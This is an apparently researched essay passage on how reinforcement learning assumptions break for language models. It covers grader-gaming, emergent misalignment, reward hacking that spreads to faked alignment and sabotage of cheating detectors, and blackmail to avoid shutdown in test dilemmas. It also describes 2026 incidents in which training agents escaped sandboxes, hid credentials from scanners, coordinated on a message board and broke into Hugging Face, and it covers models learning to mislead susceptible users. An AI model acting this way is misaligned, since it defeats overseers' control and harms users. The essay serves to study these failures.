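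The proxy can be a colour or an object as well as a place. In a maze, one agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape. In another game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless.

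Varying the coin's position during training fixes the CoinRun version of the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) scattered coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent still learned to find them anywhere.

A language model can tell a coin from a wall, and an instruction can specify which one matters, so this confusion is unlikely. The newer confusion is between doing the task and satisfying the grader. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected from a late o3 checkpoint, the user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that a grader rewards even ones. The model explicitly disregards the request and gives an even number. On evaluations designed to reveal such behaviour, two checkpoints chose actions aimed at the grader in 39%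 to 42% of transcripts.

More varied training may not help here. If some training levels have the coin on the left, an agent that always runs right scores badly on them, and training corrects it. But a model that works out what each grader wants scores well however much the tasks vary, because every training task has a grader. Højmark and colleagues conclude that broader training may leave this proxy in place. Goal misgeneralisation is one of the most productive ideas from the blank-slate period, but the remedy proposed with it, more varied training, may not transfer to models that already know about the world.

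### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The CoinRun agent learned both how to jump over obstacles and where to run from the same training. A language model can already do a good deal of mathematics and programming before it receives any reward. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches the model anything new or only makes it use abilities it already has.

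Yue, Chen and colleagues addressed this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The models trained by RLVR did better than the models they started from when both had a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts.

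Suppose, for example, that a starting model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. On average, it will solve 2% of them with one attempt each and over 99% with 256. Training then produces a model that always solves eight of the problems and never solves the other two, so it scores 80% with either one attempt or 256. The trained model is much more useful, but it solves only problems the starting model could already solve, and it has lost the ability to solve the other two.

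*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR with correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems by 29.1 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain had to come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning by writing out code, which it did in about 65% of answers before training and over 90% afterwards. They attribute the increase to PPO-style clipping, which can favour an already likely behaviour even when rewards are random. The same rewards often produced no gain in models from other families, including Llama.

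The result may be due more to Qwen than to reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining, since the model could often complete a problem's text when given only the opening part. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement.

The main evidence on the other side comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of reasoning tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many times it tried.

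The same training can both bring out abilities a model already had and give it a new one. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which in practice means never. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 99%, it will complete the proof 61% of the time. The training has then brought out the model's existing ability to do each of the 50 steps, and it has also added the ability to prove the theorem.

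Training still cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs. A learner that starts with no knowledge relies on random exploration to find new behaviour, but pretraining largely determines what a language model will try. This is one reason the choice of pretraining data can so strongly affect the outcome of reinforcement learning, for a model's character as well as its mathematical ability.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

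In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect on unrelated questions largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it either.

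None of the 6,000 pieces of code used in training describes a dictator, so the model must have learned about dictators elsewhere. One explanation is that the code serves as evidence during training about who is writing. Somebody who slips flaws into other people's programs without telling them is probably malicious, and the model has already learned how malicious people talk. When a teacher writes the same code for a class, it isn't evidence of malice.

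Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this malicious character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on incorrect car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Turning up the feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

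Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment bears most directly on the blank-slate assumption. They trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and misalignment spread again. A model fine-tuned on thousands of words of bad advice could in principle copy the manner of that text, but a reward is a single number per answer and doesn't describe a character. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. Some of these models referred to themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

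Nadaf tested the idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by locating the character in the model's internal activity before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, after prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences from four unrelated subject areas shared a small set of directions. When Nadaf removed those directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding those shared directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

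This is strong evidence for selection, with two reservations. First, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally. Second, the contrast with educational code did not appear in this smaller model's actual answers, and the models trained on educational code gave slightly more misaligned answers than those trained on the insecure version.

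Fiction is the obvious source of such characters in a model's training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to a million web documents, and the best matches were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs written from the same content did. The effect apparently depends on the villain's lines appearing as the assistant's own replies.

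### Cheating that spreads

Insecure code is an artificial test because no developer would deliberately train on it, but developers do accidentally reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit with a success signal before any tests run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

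The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its scores worsened on every measure of misalignment, though the other misconduct was never rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help write code for a tool that detects cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

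Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they rewarded their model for cheating on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not develop the general malice that training on bad advice produced. How far cheating spreads to other behavior therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, and neither study justifies a single rate.

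MacDiarmid and colleagues' most useful finding is a remedy they call inoculation prompting. They told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, for instance because it would help the developers understand their environments. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

The remedy makes sense if training treats behaviour as evidence about character. Suppose 1 in 100 of the characters a model might play is a cheat who games tests 90% of the time, while the rest are honest and do so 1% of the time. After one gamed test, the probability that the character is a cheat rises from 1% to 48%. But if the prompt asks for gaming, and honest characters therefore also game the test 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%. The reward reinforces the same answer in both cases, but the prompt changes what that answer implies about the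 assistant. Explaining to a robot arm why its reward was faulty would have no such effect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique with supervised fine-tuning on four kinds of flawed data. For one of these, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that were all hard-coded to pass a visible test, and added an instruction to write code that works only on that test. Evaluated without this instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers with no added instruction. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse. Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where this could be measured.

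Wichers and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could make the method less effective. On a task meant to reduce flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Tan and colleagues' paper of the same name, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), shows that prompts can still elicit the bad behaviour. A model inoculated against the effects of insecure code behaved well by default, but a prompt telling it that it was evil easily brought the misalignment back. A prompt saying only that it writes insecure code also did so to some degree.

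So inoculation attaches the behaviour to a context instead of preventing the model from learning it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers evidence about what keeps the behaviour in that context. The researchers trained models to cheat while playing a character, such as a competitor, and measured how far the cheating stayed confined to that character. When they first taught the model to respond in character much as it does by default, then repeated the training, the measure of confinement for the competitor dropped from 34.6 points to 2.0. Bad behaviour seems to spread more easily when the model learns it in something close to its usual role, and unfortunately most commercial training takes place in that usual role.

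### Reasons and stories

If training picks out a character, developers can deliberately try to pick out a good one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional dilemmas, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools. The researchers think that, in the unfamiliar role of an agent reading a company's email, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in stories do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

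The first experiment trained Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the test, keeping only answers in which the model behaved well. This improved its behavior surprisingly little. Training on answers that also discussed the ethics of the choice helped far more. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
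|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's data, a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice in conversation, so it never practises the situation the researchers tested it on. Training on this data matched the best of the other datasets with a twenty-eighth of the text, and also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

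A result in the appendix fits the idea that behaviour is evidence of character. When the researchers generated good answers and then put a prompt urging ruthlessness in front of them during training, misalignment fell further. Decent behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when the instructions urged the opposite, just as cheating is weaker evidence of bad character when the instructions asked for it.

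Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AI systems behave admirably. None of the stories involved blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user, but training on the stories and documents together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the later training used environments aimed at harmlessness, so the result is only weak evidence that the improvement would survive long training on automatic checks.

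Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some data transfers well, while Lindsey describes what commonly happens. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the separate audit. Their models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what the models themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character.

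The incidents of summer 2026 favour the gloomier view. Anthropic had used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests. Later models still broke into other people's computers when a narrow task seemed to call for it. Kutasov and colleagues had written that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and that developers still have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

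## Are a language model's tasks separate episodes?

Every reward scores a stretch of behaviour, and developers have to decide where that stretch starts and stops. For a robot arm lifting a cup, it is one attempt. Developers kept scoring each attempt separately when they moved to language models, and counted a single answer as one attempt. Some safety researchers also valued scoring such short stretches because a system that gets no reward for later outcomes has less reason to plan for them.

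### What a reset does for a roboticist

Somebody puts the cup back after each attempt, so the attempts are independent, and an engineer can use them to estimate the arm's success rate. An arm that succeeds in 60 out of 100 attempts probably has a true success rate between 50% and 70%. This calculation is invalid if something the arm did in attempt 40 makes attempt 41 easier.

The episode also limits which rewards count towards which actions. Suppose nobody resets the cup, and the arm can end an attempt by setting it down closer to itself. The extra movement lowers the reward for this attempt by 0.02 because it adds jerkiness, but raises the reward for the next attempt by 0.10, a net gain of 0.08. Training weights each action only by the reward from its own attempt, so it treats the movement as a loss of 0.02 and the arm gradually stops making it.

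A robot arm's attempts are separate in two ways. The physical reset prevents the arm from affecting a later attempt, and because rewards are totaled separately for each attempt, affecting a later one wouldn't increase the current total. Roboticists had both kinds of separation and seldom needed to distinguish them.

An agent can learn to act for reward in later episodes even when training counts only the reward in the current one. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed this in 2020 with a small repeated game in which cooperating lowered an agent's reward in the current round and raised it in the next. They set the discount factor to 0, so the next round's reward should not have affected what the agents learned. Some agents learned to cooperate anyway, particularly when an outer process copied the agents with the best scores and discarded the others. A robot arm that always sets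 the cup down close to itself averages 0.08 more per attempt than one that doesn't, so anyone who chooses between whole policies by average score will keep it. Developers make this kind of choice whenever they decide which checkpoint to continue training from.

### One answer as the episode

InstructGPT's training episodes ended after a single response. This made training simpler, because nobody had to simulate what the user would say next, but it meant that nothing after the response could affect the score.

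Developers who test one answer at a time will miss problems that develop over a long conversation, and some of these problems appeared only after release. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per session after finding that, in sessions of 15 or more questions, it could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers had not intended. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on.

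In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split the instructions for six kinds of ordinary task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the full instructions at once. Their best attempts were only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much larger. The models tended to guess at the missing pieces, commit to an answer early and keep building on it. The experiment doesn't establish that single-answer training caused this, because Laban and colleagues didn't vary the training.

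CollabLLM, also from 2025, did vary the length of the episode. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation from each candidate reply several times, for a few turns each time. The reply's reward is the average score of these continuations, which estimates its return in the textbook sense. In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The longer episode thus captured some of the later effects of a reply that are missed when each answer is its own episode, though a simulated user cannot show how repeated contact changes a real one.

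### The safety argument for short episodes

Researchers call a model myopic if it is rewarded only for what happens in a short period, such as the next ten minutes. Training gives such a model no incentive to work toward later benefits, for example by slowly winning people's trust or copying itself somewhere safe, unless doing so also raises its score within those ten minutes.

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter formalised the argument in 2019 with a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The agent maximises its reward within one episode. A human operator sits with it in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent might persuade the operator to act for it outside, but by then it can receive no more reward, so power over the outside world would not increase its reward. They proved that the agent eventually has no incentive to seek such power, given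 certain assumptions about how it models the world.

An agent can be defined as maximising episodic reward, but Carlsmith objects in *Scheming AIs* that a trained network may not do so. Training penalises a model for giving up reward within the episode, but doesn't directly shape whether it cares about what happens after the episode.

Suppose a coding model trains on ten-minute tasks and comes to value working software. That goal doesn't include a time limit. The model would have to learn one separately, and nothing in training rewards it for doing so. As long as the goal doesn't reduce reward within the ten minutes, training won't remove it. If the model also understands that it is in training, it has a schemer's reason to score well, which is to keep developers from changing it, and its record within each episode could be perfect.

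Developers could try to train such goals out by offering a model the chance to give up reward now for something it would like later, and penalising it for accepting. This only works if the model doesn't recognise the offer as a test, so it is best done early, though a pretrained model may know a good deal about AI training before it receives its first reward. Carlsmith's objection seems right, because short episodes remove only one cause of long-range planning, which is that training rewards it. Short episodes are still worth having, since long ones actively teach a model to plan over long periods.

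### MONA

In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method that deliberately uses a short horizon. It is meant to prevent multi-step specification gaming, which an overseer may fail to recognise even after seeing every step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for the reward at its own step and for an overseer's approval, which reflects how promising the step looks for the future. The eventual outcome doesn't change the credit given to earlier steps.

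In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that easy tests get an approval score of 0.4 and thorough tests get 0.7, and that the program later passes easy tests every time and thorough tests half the time.

| | Approval | Expected later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
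| Easy tests | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorough tests | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA favours thorough ones, and the real models followed this pattern. Unlike the MONA model, the ordinarily trained model learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy, which raised its reward without improving its programs.

Another experiment had a model assess a loan application and then decide on it, with a reward that favoured decisions based on the applicant's nationality. The overseer disapproved of mentioning nationality in the assessment. The model learned to pass the information on in a disguised form under ordinary training, but not under MONA. In the third experiment, an agent on a grid pushed boxes into a hole, with a camera meant to ensure that it moved only one. The agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box and then push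 in more, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

These are small demonstrations, and the two with language models had only two steps each. If the overseer waits for the outcome and then approves whatever led to a high score, the reward depends on the outcome again, which restores the incentive MONA is meant to remove. A MONA agent also cannot learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't recognize the value of the plan's early steps, and finding such plans is much of the appeal of reinforcement learning.

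MONA doesn't resolve Carlsmith's concern either, since it withholds reward for multi-step schemes without determining the model's goals. But it is a clear example of a method based on the episodic assumption. Robotics used the boundary between episodes, across which rewards aren't counted, mostly for convenience. MONA places that boundary between steps of the same task.

### From answers to agents

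Commercial training has moved in the opposite direction, towards longer episodes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of over 500 papers by Guibin Zhang and colleagues from September 2025, calls the older setting a degenerate, single-step decision process. It treats the new one as a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state now includes the files on a computer, the programs running on it and the websites it can reach. The model sees only what its commands return, so its policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions:

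π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

An action aₜ is a message or a command, usually many tokens long, and oₜ is the output that comes back. Training adjusts the model only on the tokens it wrote, not those a tool returned.

Developers thus lose the known transitions and easy resets of plain text. To repeat an attempt, they have to restore a computer to its starting state, which takes engineering and can fail.

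Credit is also harder to assign when a single test result is the only feedback on 50 commands. Two attempts at buying a product can reach the same web page by different routes, which has no equivalent in plain text. GiGPO, a 2025 method from Lang Feng and colleagues, compares what each attempt did next from that page. It beat GRPO by more than 12% on simulated household tasks and more than 9% on simulated shopping. Alexander Golubev and colleagues reported in 2025 that multi-turn training raised an open model's success rate at repairing real software from 20% to 39%.

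Long tasks involve more text than a model can read at once, so developers also train models to keep notes. MemAgent, from 2025, reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a short memory after each one. The reward for the final answer also trains the note-taking. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, it could answer questions about texts of 3.5 million tokens with a performance loss of less than 5%. The training algorithm treats this whole process as one episode. But the model learns that written information helps the next reader, a copy of itself with no other memory of the task, and this skill does not depend on both copies being in the same episode.

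OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's early internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public instructions for the task asked for them to be published on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could do that too. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that monitors have to judge whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable when the result is not. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer. OpenAI paused internal access until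 it had new tests and monitoring in place.

### The runs that were not separate

An accident at OpenAI showed that episodes meant to be separate can share stored data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in training and evaluation work on isolated virtual computers, and that in most settings the company intends them to have no contact with one another. Each attempt started on a new virtual computer, but many agents used the same internal service for software packages, and whatever an agent wrote there remained after its attempt ended.

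On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in shared storage asking other agents to upload it. According to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary, other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, until the storage was serving as a message board.

| Dates in 2026 | Kind of run | What the agents did |
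|---|---|---|
| May and June | Training | Left requests and information for one another; some reached the internet |
| 26 June to 4 July | Evaluation of hacking ability | Took control of the storage service, which then failed |
| 8 to 13 July | Evaluation of hacking ability | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face |
| 13 to 19 July | Evaluation of hacking ability | Broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure |

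The break-in at Hugging Face happened in evaluation, where rewards no longer change the weights, but the behaviour behind it had developed in training. When OpenAI rebuilt the storage service for security reasons in early July, it also wiped the message board. Agents started another within days. Most of them ran on an internal research model that had trained while the first board existed, so they were still disposed to write messages after the storage was cleared.

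OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model. Unauthorised communication stayed at a roughly constant rate, but its serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply as training went on. Notes often began as one agent's external memory or as a test of the system, and another agent would then find them and infer that other agents were present. OpenAI thinks the behaviour generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, in which agents divide up a task and benefit from helping one another.

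The accounting barrier explains only part of this. An agent that reads an answer on the board scores higher in its own attempt, so training reinforces reading the board. Asking for help also raises the agent's score if the reply arrives in time. Giving help with nothing in return should not benefit the agent that gives it. Suppose one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds. GRPO gives that attempt a weight of 2.65, but if it shares the answer and three others succeed too, its weight drops to 1. Trading one answer for another could benefit both sides, and OpenAI gives a message offering such a trade as representative of what it saw. Otherwise, the tendency to help other attempts must come from something other than the reward for the attempt, and the collaboration training is a plausible source.

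METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July evaluations, counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found a good deal of generosity among the agents. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something for the group. Others arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after their own run had ended, and the agent that founded the board had a designated successor.

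This behavior resembles what Carlsmith warned about, a model trained on reward within episodes that acts for the sake of something beyond them, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. METR reports that agents recruiting for the risky experiments looked for others who had little of their budget left, and argued that those who had already spoiled their chances had nothing to lose. The agents also shared an immediate aim, which was to find a general way to cheat on tasks that many of them could not complete. This looks more like a habit of cooperating, extended beyond its usual limits, than a long-term goal. Still, it refutes the simpler belief that reward within the episode produces agents who care only about their own episode.

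Shared answers also distort the roboticist's statistics. If 100 agents each have a 5% chance of solving a problem on their own, about 5 will succeed on average. If they work one after another and everyone copies the first correct answer once it appears, about 81 will succeed on average, and the evaluator will conclude that a hard problem is easy. This is a realistic worry. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages, some containing test answers, that agents posted to a German website over six weeks under 3,700 names they had given themselves. Researchers thought the agents were probably undergoing internal tests of their hacking ability. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* adds that some posts were about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated.

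### Persistence and its price

A robot arm's attempt ends after 100 steps whether or not the cup has moved, but an agent with a very large budget can keep going. OpenAI concluded that this persistence, which makes its models useful on hard problems, had amplified their misbehaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the hacking evaluation, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

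OpenAI says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the answer, because they believed the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The original evaluation did not use these, so the incident is poor evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. It is better evidence about training and testing, where developers had relied on the runs being separate. An internal team noticed activity on the board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what it meant.

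OpenAI's remedies address both the barriers and the persistence. It removed shared credentials from new research workloads and began isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share. It is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so an agent can be rewarded for ending an episode in which it cannot succeed. It is also building environments to train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from one another.

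In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It now required monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

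Containment failed again within five weeks, this time during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that the mechanism for stopping it did not work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

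OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November 2026 its frontier models trained without live internet access, and its strongest models continually tested the containment. A central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Roboticists have always had a similar stop button, mainly to protect people and equipment from the robot arm and hardly ever to keep one attempt from affecting the next.

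## Is the environment of a language model fixed?

Reinforcement learning theory assumes a stationary environment. OpenAI's agents broke this assumption by leaving notes in shared storage, which changed what later agents found there. The assumption also fails more generally for language models. People are part of a chatbot's environment, and its answers can change them. A model may also recognise when it is being trained or tested, and behave differently in ordinary use.

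### What a fixed environment buys

If the transition probabilities p and the reward function stay fixed and the discount factor γ is below 1, a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every state and at every time step. An engineer who finds it can stop training. Old data also stay useful, because the first attempt and the thousandth are evidence about the same p.

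Suppose a robot arm has tried two ways of gripping a cup 1,000 times each. Pinching works 90% of the time and scooping works 70%. Then somebody replaces the cup with a smoother one, and pinching works only 40% of the time. A learner that averages all its attempts needs about 670 more pinches before pinching looks worse than scooping. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result needs about five, but its estimates keep fluctuating even when the cup stays the same.

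Roboticists face a more abrupt change when they train a policy in simulation, where it can make many attempts without breaking anything, and then run it on hardware. Simulated friction, weight and delay never quite match the real ones. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics from episode to episode so that the real machine resembles one more variation. When OpenAI used this method for its 2018 robot hand, the physical hand turned a block to a median of 13 target positions in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without the variations. In the Rubik's cube project that followed, the policy also had a memory, so it could adjust to the hand's physics as it ran.

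Randomisation works because engineers can list most of what might differ, and because friction, unlike people, does not respond to the policy's attempts to earn reward.

### Whose judgement counts when people change?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a person's cognitive state, θ, to the standard model. This state covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the state of the world.

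In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes the material, so the first exposure earns −100. But it also makes him a believer, so each further exposure earns +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original view. The table gives the totals over ten steps, counting doing nothing as 0.

| Whose judgement counts | Always show the material | Never show it |
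|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

If Bob's judgement at each step counts, turning him into a believer is worthwhile over any period longer than two steps. If only his final judgement counts, it is worthwhile even in a single step. Using his initial judgement protects him here, but if he had started as a believer, the same rule would keep him one even if he later had doubts.

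Including θ in the state would make this environment stationary again, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it would not settle which Bob the system should serve. The numbers alone can't determine this either, because the same numbers could describe somebody who hates running, takes it up with encouragement and is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards unwelcome influence or is too cautious to be practical. One objective allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the outcome to inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

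They consider standard RLHF close to using the final judgement, because raters compare answers after reading them. If an answer's flattery or false confidence sways a rater, this happens before the rater scores it.

Short episodes remove some of these incentives, but they can also hide the harm that influence does. A recommender system that maximizes only its immediate reward will choose clickbait, even though users will trust its recommendations less afterwards.

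### Learning which users to mislead

These examples show what an optimal policy would do, but not what training produces. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected ratings of the updated model's replies and trained it again.

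In one setting, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. If 20 of 1,000 idealised users reward encouragement and 980 reward good advice, good advice for everyone earns 980 thumbs up and encouragement for everyone earns 20, but giving each group the response it rewards earns all 1,000, so the model has an incentive to treat them differently. In the experiment, the model could identify users who rewarded encouragement from background text implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though other cues worked too.

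Standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not reveal the problem, since a model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where a booking tool failed, the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to tell them that their booking had gone through.

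No real users took part, so the study cannot show how common such behaviour would be. Most of it concerns finding susceptible people rather than changing them, since the conversations about temptation lasted for only one reply. In the setting closest to Bob's case, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead and then rate the chatbot highly. But the researchers made the simulated users enjoy the harmful choice, which they admit is unrealistic. Training over up to ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two. The study is good evidence that approval can teach a model to exploit people's differences, but only weak evidence that it teaches long campaigns of influence.

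### The GPT-4o update

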